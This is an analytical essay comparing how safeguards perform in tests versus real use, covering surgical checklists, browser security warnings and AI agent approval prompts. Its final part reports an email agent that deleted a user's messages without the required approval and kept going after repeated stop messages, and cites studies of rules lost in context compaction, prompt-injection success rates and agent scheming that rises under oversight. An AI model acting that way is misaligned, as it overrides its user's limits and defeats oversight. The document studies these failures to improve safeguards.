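The checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points. Before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the procedure and its site, and has consented. They also check for allergies, breathing risks and likely blood loss, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

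Before the first incision, all team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and discuss what could go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse checks the count of needles and sponges and the labels on any specimens, and the team reviews the plan for recovery.

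Unlike an approval prompt, the checklist also makes people talk to each other and reminds them of things they might have forgotten. Its benefits could come from these effects rather than from stopping wrong actions.

### Eight pilot hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospital introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The hospitals ranged from large teaching hospitals in Toronto and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

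The pilot hospitals used the checklist under favourable conditions. Each hospital needed a local investigator to lead the project and its management's backing, and used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms. The researchers told the local leads where their hospitals were falling short, gave them a training video and visited every site. A full-time data collector at each hospital tracked the patients.

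Even so, teams often skipped steps. The researchers tracked six, including giving antibiotics, counting sponges and confirming the patient's identity aloud. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards.

After one lower-income hospital adopted the checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The fall in infections looks like a real effect of giving more patients antibiotics on time. At one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though the share of patients for whom teams carried out all six steps stayed at 94%. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped. The hospital may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

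### Ontario after the mandate

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used routine health records to compare two three-month periods at each hospital. One ended three months before the hospital introduced its checklist, and the other began three months after. The earlier periods included 109,341 operations in total, and the later periods included 106,370.

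After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death in hospital or within 30 days was 0.71% before the checklist and 0.65% after (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so the data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the risk of death to a 3% increase. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

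The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist and who co-wrote the pilot study, argues that the Ontario study was too small. He points out in *When checklists work and when they don't* that deaths fell by 9% and that many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death. A standard power calculation supports his objection. A study would need nearly 300,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%.

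But the Ontario study was large enough to rule out an effect like the one in the pilot, as Urbach and colleagues point out. Deaths in the pilot fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a ratio of about 0.53, which is far outside the Ontario interval. The checklist almost certainly did not halve the death rate in Ontario, though it may have saved some lives.

### Why the results differ

Urbach and colleagues subtitled a follow-up report, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" People who think Ontario underdelivered usually begin by questioning whether surgical teams followed the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. They collected these figures themselves, typically by having a nurse record whether the team had completed the checklist. Gawande cites British research in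 which almost all hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in only 9% of cases.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' medical records. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. Part of the gap comes from a strict scoring rule, under which an item counted only if someone said it aloud at the right time. But the staff had agreed to the recording, so they may have been more careful than usual. An AI agent's approval log has a similar weakness to the medical records, since it registers a click whether or not the user read the prompt.

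It is harder to tell how well the checklist would have worked if everyone had used it properly. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower in those operations but 57% higher in operations where teams did not complete it. Skipping a new checklist should not make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. More likely, teams skipped it when patients were already doing badly, in which case the 77% figure also overstates the checklist's benefit.

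A commentary on KevinMD (2014), a blog for physicians, rejects outright the defence that Ontario's staff used the checklist badly. It argues that researchers should judge checklists by intention to use, as they judge drugs in trials. Gawande compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. The commentary is right about the ministry's decision, because a mandate leads to some poor use, but the study is little evidence of what the checklist can do when teams follow it, as Gawande points out.

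Poor training and weak local leadership could explain the poor use of the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher and former surgeon, admits to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015). He argues that ticking boxes is easy and that the checklist's real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. He thinks most Ontario hospitals tried to do the right thing but didn't get the help they needed.

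Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Gawande also thinks the researchers measured outcomes too soon, because large programmes take time to work. However, Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they measured outcomes over longer periods. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and so might have been more enthusiastic, did no better than the rest.

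Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was already below the pilot hospitals' rate afterwards, largely because the operations were less risky. About 61% were day surgery, compared with 10% in the pilot. But the results for Ontario patients who stayed in hospital weaken this explanation. Their death rate started at 1.71%, higher than in the pilot, and fell only to 1.58%. Ontario's teams may already have been doing most of what the checklist asks, but the study has no data on that.

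The remaining possibility is that the pilot study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the hospitals could have affected the results. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not explain the fall in complications. This only partly rules out a Hawthorne effect, because teams without an observer still knew that their hospital was trying out a checklist and counting complications. Urbach and colleagues add that thousands of hospitals have introduced checklists, so some will improve by chance, and those are more likely to publish their results.

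The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, but surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

### A randomised trial and later programmes

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties started without the checklist and adopted it one after another over several months. The researchers could therefore compare each specialty before and after it adopted the checklist, and adjust for changes over time.

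Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where teams used all three parts of the checklist, and to 12.4% in the intention-to-treat analysis, which includes every operation after the checklist was introduced. Teams used the whole checklist in 73.4% of operations, so incomplete use reduced the measured benefit only slightly. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be due to chance.

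This trial is better evidence than the pilot study that the checklist can prevent complications, but it has weaknesses. Randomising only five specialties could not balance the groups well, and orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% afterwards. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large effect, but their adjusted analysis left out operations where the checklist was not fully used. The published figures also imply a complication rate of about 15% in those operations, well below the 19.9% before the checklist was introduced. Partial use may have helped, or complications may have been falling anyway.

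South Carolina tried a supported rollout of the checklist on a larger scale. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the organisers invited every hospital in the state to join a twelve-step programme. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the hospitals that completed it and went from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others.

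The two groups had similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison more convincing than a before-and-after study. But the 14 hospitals chose to take part and finished the programme, so they may have been better run or making other improvements at the same time. A similar programme in another state would probably have a smaller average effect across all hospitals, since most of South Carolina's did not complete it.

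Gawande cites two more successes. A programme at US Veterans Affairs hospitals that included a day of team training cut deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals, an effect that would fit within Ontario's confidence interval. In Scotland, where every hospital had a local champion, death rates were flat for three years before the rollout and fell for three years after it.

Training does not guarantee success, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, covers a US programme that provided team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery halved, but overall mortality was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% afterwards.

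Together, these studies suggest that the checklist can reduce complications when hospitals support it well, and that a mandate alone achieves much less. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because the one randomised trial was too small to determine whether the checklist reduces them.

### Scoring the two studies

For a health ministry deciding whether to require the checklist in all its hospitals, the pilot and Ontario studies differ most clearly on four PRECIS-2 domains. The scores below are for hospitals and their surgical teams, because patients entered both studies without any special effort to recruit them.

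| Domain | Pilot | Ontario | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Recruitment | 2 | 5 | The pilot chose eight hospitals and required a local lead and management support. The Ontario study covered nearly all the province's surgical hospitals. |
| Organisation | 2 | 5 | The pilot's researchers helped train staff and visited each site. Ontario's hospitals managed with their usual resources and support. |
| Flexibility of adherence | 3 | 4 | The pilot gave hospitals feedback on their weaknesses but kept patients whose teams skipped steps. Ontario published compliance figures, but teams could easily tick the boxes and carry on as before. |
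| Follow-up | 2 | 5 | Trained data collectors tracked patients in the pilot and watched more than a third of the operations. The Ontario study used routine records. |

The Ontario study is closer to the results the ministry would get from a mandate. But Loudon and colleagues designed PRECIS-2 for randomised trials, and neither study was one. Without randomisation, it remains uncertain how much of either result was due to the checklist.

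Urbach and colleagues think a trial randomising whole hospitals would have been feasible. Ontario's hospitals introduced their checklists at different times between June 2008 and September 2010. If the ministry had randomised the order, the rollout would have been a randomised trial under ordinary conditions.

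## Browser security warnings in the laboratory and in the field

Web browsers had a confirmation step long before AI agents did. When a site looks dangerous, the browser shows a warning, and the user must leave or confirm that they want to continue. Laboratory studies in the 2000s suggested that most people ignore these warnings. But when researchers recorded what people did in their own browsers in 2013, users heeded five of the six types of warning more than half the time.

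### What triggers a warning

Chrome and Firefox show malware and phishing warnings for sites on a list that Google maintains. Malware sites are built to infect visitors' computers, and phishing sites are built to trick people into giving away passwords. Very few harmless sites end up on the list, so nearly all of these warnings are correct.

SSL warnings are less reliable. SSL encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and uses a digital certificate to verify the site's identity. If the browser can't verify the certificate, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set up the server badly or let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish an attack from these mistakes.

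Researchers measure the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue to the site. Dismissing a warning counts as a miss if the warning is correct, but may be the right choice if it is a false alarm.

### Two laboratory studies

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) paid 67 customers of one bank $25 each to look up account details online in a Harvard classroom building. Some used their own accounts. Others played a doctor and used a test account, and some of them also read that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe.

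During the last three tasks, the researchers added increasingly obvious signs of an attack. First they removed the lock icon and the "https" that mark a secure connection. Next they removed a picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real login page. Finally they replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised closing the site. The connection to the bank was secure throughout.

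Nobody withheld their password when the lock icon disappeared, and only two people did when the picture disappeared. The warning page had more effect, especially on people using their own accounts:

| Group | People who saw the warning | Entered the password anyway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own account | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Role-playing | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Role-playing, with a security instruction | 17 | 12 (71%) |

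Across all three clues, people using their own accounts behaved more securely than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037). The difference between them and just the role-players who got no security instruction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). This is only moderate evidence that role-playing makes people careless, but that effect is plausible because a role-player who gives away the doctor's password loses nothing.

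In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) studied SSL warnings in several browsers. They surveyed 409 people online, and fewer than half said they would continue to a site after seeing a warning. They then had 100 people look up information in a laboratory, where most clicked through the warnings. On their bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, but 55% did in Firefox 3, whose new warning took more steps to dismiss. On a university library's website, the rates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Lorrie Faith Cranor, one of the researchers, told SC Magazine that security warnings "are not an effective way of addressing computer security".

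### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used statistics from people who had agreed to share data about their browser use with Google or Mozilla, the makers of Chrome and Firefox. The data covered 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. These were the click-through rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
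| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can work well. They also suspect that people who share their data click through more readily than others, in which case the true rates would be lower. But Chrome's SSL warnings, the only type that most users clicked through, made up two-thirds of the sample. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of warnings of each type gives an overall click-through rate of about 53%.

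The Firefox SSL figure is also less reliable than the others. It comes from about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions of the browser, and it depends on whether to count warnings that appeared inside a frame embedded in a larger page, where users might not notice them. With those included, the click-through rate was only 4.3%. Akhawe and Felt sensibly excluded them, because users can't heed a warning they never saw.

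### Why field users were more careful

Part of the difference between the laboratory and field results comes from changes to the warnings. Many early studies tested toolbars and pop-up boxes that browsers had replaced with full-page warnings by 2013. The closest comparison is between the SSL warning in Firefox 3 and its 2013 successor, which had the same layout but different wording. The click-through rate was 55% to 60% for the Firefox 3 warning in Sunshine and colleagues' laboratory and 33% for its successor in the field.

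The laboratory setting probably explains some of that drop. Akhawe and Felt describe a replication of the 2009 study in which 80% of Firefox users clicked through the warning on their bank's site. In an exit survey, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory participants who leave a suspicious page fail the task, whereas people browsing normally can often find the same information elsewhere.

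The choice of website may matter too. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but on some days ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they had visited before. If people treat SSL warnings similarly, asking participants to visit their own bank's website would raise the click-through rate.

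Laboratory conditions can also make people more careful than usual. Schechter and colleagues point out that their participants knew someone was observing them, had already seen two signs of an attack, and had no urgent reason to log in, such as a bill due that day. But the university setting and the fee may have made them less careful. Patrick argues in *Commentary on new usable security research* that, on balance, these conditions exaggerated how often people ignore security indicators in real life.

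The surgical checklist did better in a closely supported pilot than in routine use, whereas browser warnings mostly did worse in the laboratory than in the field. An artificial test can therefore overstate or understate how well a safeguard works. A test of approval prompts on a borrowed laptop full of invented files could do either. Participants have nothing to lose if the agent deletes a file, so they may approve requests carelessly, but they may also read the prompts more carefully for an hour than they would in daily use.

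### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

The two browsers used the same list of dangerous sites but showed malware warnings in different situations. If a reputable news site displayed an advertisement from a listed site, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings about sites they trusted. This probably explains why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied from 11.2% to 24.9% by week, while Firefox's barely changed.

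For SSL warnings, part of the 37-point gap may come from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite being warned. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox, a rate of 50%, but nine of ten in Chrome, a rate of 90%.

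Chrome also did not let users continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, when the certificate check failed. Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that users could dismiss, so their Chrome figures left out sites where people might have been especially careful. They estimate that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the gap.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much the warning's design mattered, using a randomised experiment in Chrome in August 2013. They assigned users to the normal warning or one of six alternatives, including a copy of Firefox's, and recorded about 131,000 warnings. The Firefox copy reduced the click-through rate by about 12 points, from 67.9% to 56.1%. The real Firefox warning also had a final confirmation box, which might have removed another 8 points. The design therefore explains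 between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers.

Some popular ideas had almost no effect. Pictures of a policeman and a criminal staring at the user changed the rate by less than two percentage points. The copied warning required two clicks to continue, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. An approval prompt that only repeats "Are you sure?" may not stop many people either.

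### A redesign that carried over

Google's researchers then designed a new SSL warning with simpler text, a bright blue button to leave, and a link to continue that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a test of the warning on randomly chosen users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014. Users continued past the old warning 69.1% of the time. The new text alone reduced this to 67.9%, and the new text and design together to 41.7%.

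Google then released the new warning to everyone. Among ordinary users who shared their data, the click-through rate fell from 63% to 38%, and was still 39% several months later. The rates differed somewhat from those in the experiment, but the drop of 25 percentage points was close to the experiment's 27. The experiment had also tested real warnings during normal browsing, so the main difference was that its participants had chosen to use unfinished software.

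The new warning made people more cautious but did little to help them understand the danger. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the warning text and asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking email. They could answer that a hacker might read their email, which was correct, or that their computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% with the old text. That's a real improvement, but someone guessing at random would do just as well.

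### Habituation and other reasons for clicking through

People who see the same warning repeatedly may start to dismiss it automatically, which researchers call habituation or warning fatigue. Akhawe and Felt found some signs of this in Chrome. The most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, had a click-through rate of 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. Users also dismissed it faster. About half of its click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. However, an expired certificate may surprise users more, because it often appears on a site that used to work.

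*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they encountered real warnings. Their reasons for continuing or leaving varied with the situation, and the researchers found no dominant problem such as habituation. The survey answers are better evidence about motives than click times are, although people who dismiss a warning without thinking may not be able to explain why.

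Habituation could be a major problem for agents even if it is a minor one for browsers. Felt and colleagues report that most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, whereas someone using an agent may see many approval prompts in an afternoon. An agent could show fewer prompts by remembering the user's earlier decisions. Weinberger's *A Week to Remember* compared six rules for how long a browser should remember a user's decision about a warning, in a field experiment lasting several months, and reports substantial differences between them.

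### What click-through rates leave out

Click-through rate is a surrogate outcome, and a fairly good one for malware and phishing warnings, because almost every warning is correct and clicking through exposes the user to a real threat. It's a much weaker surrogate for SSL warnings, because false alarms couldn't be identified in either Akhawe and Felt's study or the later Chrome experiments.

Suppose two SSL warning designs each appear 1,000 times, 10 of them during real attacks. With the first design, users click through 699 false alarms and one attack. With the second, they click through 396 false alarms and four attacks. The second has the lower click-through rate, 40% instead of 70%, but it lets four times as many attacks succeed. Nothing suggests that Chrome's redesign had this effect, but click-through rates alone couldn't have revealed it.

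Leaving a page doesn't always mean the user stayed safe, either. Some of Sunshine and colleagues' participants found the Firefox 3 warning so hard to get past that they asked to switch browsers. In the field, a user who switched would count as having heeded the warning. Google's researchers had no direct way to measure how many people switched, so they watched for complaints on Chrome's help pages. The same problem arises with approval prompts if a user rejects an agent's action and then runs the command by hand.

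### Scoring the studies

For a browser maker that wants to know how well its warnings protect ordinary users, the two laboratory studies and the 2013 field study might score as follows on four PRECIS-2 domains:

| Domain | 2007 laboratory | 2009 laboratory | 2013 field | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Recruitment | 1 | 1 | 4 | Volunteers came to the laboratory studies, where researchers staged the warnings. The field study used warnings that people met while browsing, but only from those who shared their data. |
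| Setting | 2 | 2 | 5 | Laboratory participants visited real websites in an artificial environment. Field users were on their own devices. |
| Flexibility of delivery | 1 | 2 | 5 | The 2007 study showed a copied warning after two other clues, in a fixed order. The 2009 study chose the sites and tasks. The field study left the browsers' normal behaviour alone. |
| Primary outcome | 3 | 2 | 2 | Entering a password is closer to harm than clicking through a warning, though no real attacker was waiting for it. |

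The field study is the most pragmatic overall, but the 2007 study has the better outcome measure. The 2007 study also varied whose account was at risk while keeping the tasks and warnings the same, which the field study couldn't do. Developers could test approval prompts similarly by randomly assigning participants to work with either their own files or files that the researchers supply. As in the bank study, researchers could simulate the danger, so that participants believe their files are at risk when they aren't.

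## A confirmation rule that held on a test inbox and failed on a real one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's record of the session, which removed the instruction to wait.

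### What happened

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and can operate email and other services. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue told it to check this inbox too, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

Yue posted a screenshot of what happened next, which Willison (2026) describes on a programming blog. The agent ran a series of commands, one with a comment about trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer, a Mac mini, to shut it down.

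The screenshot is evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but the only source for the weeks of successful testing and the cause of the failure is Yue's account, which is plausible but incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed one. The agent later admitted breaking the rule, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

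Sources disagree even on how much damage the agent did. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports a loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete emails".

### How compaction can drop an instruction

A language model retains nothing from one step of a session to the next, so at each step the surrounding software sends it the history so far. This includes the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and everything its tools returned, such as the full text of each email. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

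In context compaction, the software has a model summarise the work so far when the history approaches the limit. The summary then replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the context window.

The summary has to leave out almost everything. In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), histories of 100,000 tokens typically shrank to a few hundred. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task. If so, a summary would keep the goal of finding emails to delete but could drop the instruction to wait for approval, which the agent doesn't need in order to continue.

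If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, Yue's instruction stayed in the agent's context throughout, and more weeks of testing on that inbox would have repeated the same easy case.

### A replica of the incident

Wang and colleagues built a mock inbox of 460 emails and gave an agent much the same instruction as Yue's. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the history once it passed 100,000. They ran the agent up to that point 20 times, then continued each run five separate times, each with a different message, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. None of the messages authorised deletion.

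The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). This fits Yue's explanation well, though it can't confirm what happened on Yue's computer. The experiment used only one model and 20 separate summaries, so the percentages are rough.

The researchers then repeated the 100 sessions from the same summaries and inbox state, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of them, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. So losing the rule was probably not the only problem. At least one summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

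### How often rules disappear

Other experiments in 2026 found the same weakness, but at very different rates:

| Where the rules came from | Share of rules kept after compaction |
|---|---:|
| Wang and colleagues' mock inbox | 25% |
| Rules that Wang and colleagues inserted into long histories | 17% on average |
| 126 rules in reports of software problems (Wang and colleagues) | 29% at best |
| 269 rules in 44 real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |

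The results from the real sessions look much better, partly because Salle and colleagues used a broader definition of a rule. More than a third of their rules described features the user wanted, and summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. Summaries dropped 36.8% of the rules about what the agent should not do or touch, which are closer to Yue's instruction. They still kept 63% of these rules, more than twice the best result for the software reports. The sessions also used different models and software, so the gap doesn't show how much the artificial tests exaggerated the problem. But the 17% figure is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary coding sessions.

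A lost rule does harm only if the agent then does something the rule would have prevented. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rule prohibited. The models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After compaction they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. Compaction therefore removed almost two-thirds of the rule's benefit.

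This is close to a worst case, because every session ended with a request to break the rule and Chen allowed only very short summaries. When Chen varied the word limit in another experiment, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word summaries.

Summaries can also contain false claims of permission. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked about 2,100 summaries by two small models. In 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, Chu found approvals that nobody had given or that someone had withdrawn. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although the effect was smaller in a later set.

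### Rules that the software enforces

Yue's instruction required confirmation only while the model followed it. The software that carries out the agent's actions can instead enforce confirmation by holding each deletion until the user approves it. That rule is outside the text that compaction rewrites, so a bad summary can't remove it.

Developers can also protect a rule's text from compaction without enforcing the rule. Chen found no decay when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software kept intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. But Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. The difference probably depends on whether the software reloads the memory after compaction or leaves it in the history to be summarised.

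Chen also eliminated violations by putting the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. That looks better than the 13 failures in Wang and colleagues' inbox, but Chen's agents made only one decision after compaction, while the inbox agent kept working through hundreds of emails. Protecting the text is worthwhile and takes few tokens, but I would not rely on it alone for deletions.

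Software enforcement also has to cover the right action. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw set-up that blocks shell commands by default, allows six of them, and lets approvals for exceptions expire after 30 minutes. The five models that completed the most tasks on OpenClaw still had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%. A list of allowed commands gives little protection if one of them can both read and delete email. It is unclear how Yue had configured these controls. Since the task was only to suggest deletions, read-only access to the inbox would have been enough.

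The same applies to stopping an agent. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of Yue's messages in the screenshot was just that word. A control that depends on exact wording may work every time in a calm test and fail when someone is panicking.

### Whether realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour

One incident can't show that tests usually make agents look too safe. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks and found higher unsafe rates in more realistic environments, but they base this finding mainly on two examples. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools inside isolated containers, harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks with a potential for harm. In ToolEmu, where the tools are simulated, the failure rate was 23.9%.

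These figures aren't directly comparable. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in the ToolEmu study, so the other agents were closer to the OpenAgentSafety range. But human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures identified in ToolEmu as real risks, and removing the rest would widen the gap. The two benchmarks also use different tasks.

Li and colleagues' own experiment is more informative because it ran the same twelve models on two prompt-injection benchmarks. They classify AgentDojo as containerised and InjecAgent as a less realistic sandbox. Attacks succeeded more often on AgentDojo for every model, with success rates from 40% to 100%. On InjecAgent, the rate was 0% for ten models, and 2% and 42% for the other two.

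GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all went from 0% on InjecAgent to 100% on AgentDojo, so differences between models can't explain this result, though differences in the attacks, tasks or scoring still could. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. But such agents should have failed on InjecAgent too, so something besides realism was probably involved.

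Realism can also make an agent look safer. Li and colleagues cite WASP, a test on live websites. Attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. A more capable agent could do more damage in the same environment.

Unsafe behaviour may well be more common in live use than in many sandboxes, but these comparisons don't show how much to adjust a sandbox result.

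### What "setting" includes

PRECIS-2 gives a trial's setting a single score, but an AI agent's setting has several features that can affect a safeguard in different ways, not counting which actions the test includes.

Yue blames the volume of data, and Wang and colleagues tested its effect directly. In one set of sessions, summaries kept up to about 90% of rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, one of the better summarisers kept 36%. A developer can easily reproduce volume by filling a mock inbox with old emails.

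Session length matters separately because a long session can go through many compactions. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary built on the previous one, so an omitted rule was unlikely to return. The omissions were hard to detect from the agents' task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often made no measurable difference to performance.

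Other people add instructions that the agent has to interpret. Of the 42 false approvals Chu traced, 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve anything, such as a remark that certain changes "don't need approval". Another 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn. A test with one user who never changes their mind would miss both problems. A real inbox also contains messages from strangers, any of which could carry a prompt injection.

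Real permissions mainly affect the consequences of what an agent does. A good mock service can respond to a delete command almost exactly as the real one does. Li, Choe and colleagues compared responses from their mock versions of Gmail, Slack and other services with those from real accounts, and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug. But even a perfect copy of Gmail can't show what else an agent could reach on someone's computer, or whether that person has a backup.

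### When an agent can recognise a test

An agent may also notice clues that it is in a test, such as a fictional company or an implausibly tidy inbox. If it then behaves more cautiously, the test has a similar problem to an unblinded drug trial. Patients who know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo may behave differently, so the result combines the effect of the drug with the effect of knowing which one they are taking.

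The analogy isn't exact, because an agent that recognises a sandbox can detect that it is in a trial but not which group it is in. If the same clues are present with and without a guardrail, the comparison between the two groups is still fair, but dangerous actions may become rare in both, which leaves the guardrail little to stop. Hiding the test also makes a safeguard trial more pragmatic, because an agent in ordinary use has no test to recognise, whereas blinding can make a drug trial less pragmatic, because patients in ordinary care know what they are taking.

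Some evidence suggests that agents respond to such details. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hopman and colleagues that measures scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%, while increasing oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%. These results show that small changes to an environment can have large effects and that more oversight doesn't always make an agent behave better, though neither shows that the agents recognised a test.

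Developers could measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. Wang and colleagues' mock inbox would be a good candidate. Most of its emails came from the Enron archive, which researchers have used since 2004, so the model may have recognised them. The model still deleted emails, but it could do so at a different rate in an inbox it had never seen.

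### When a sandbox is the right setting

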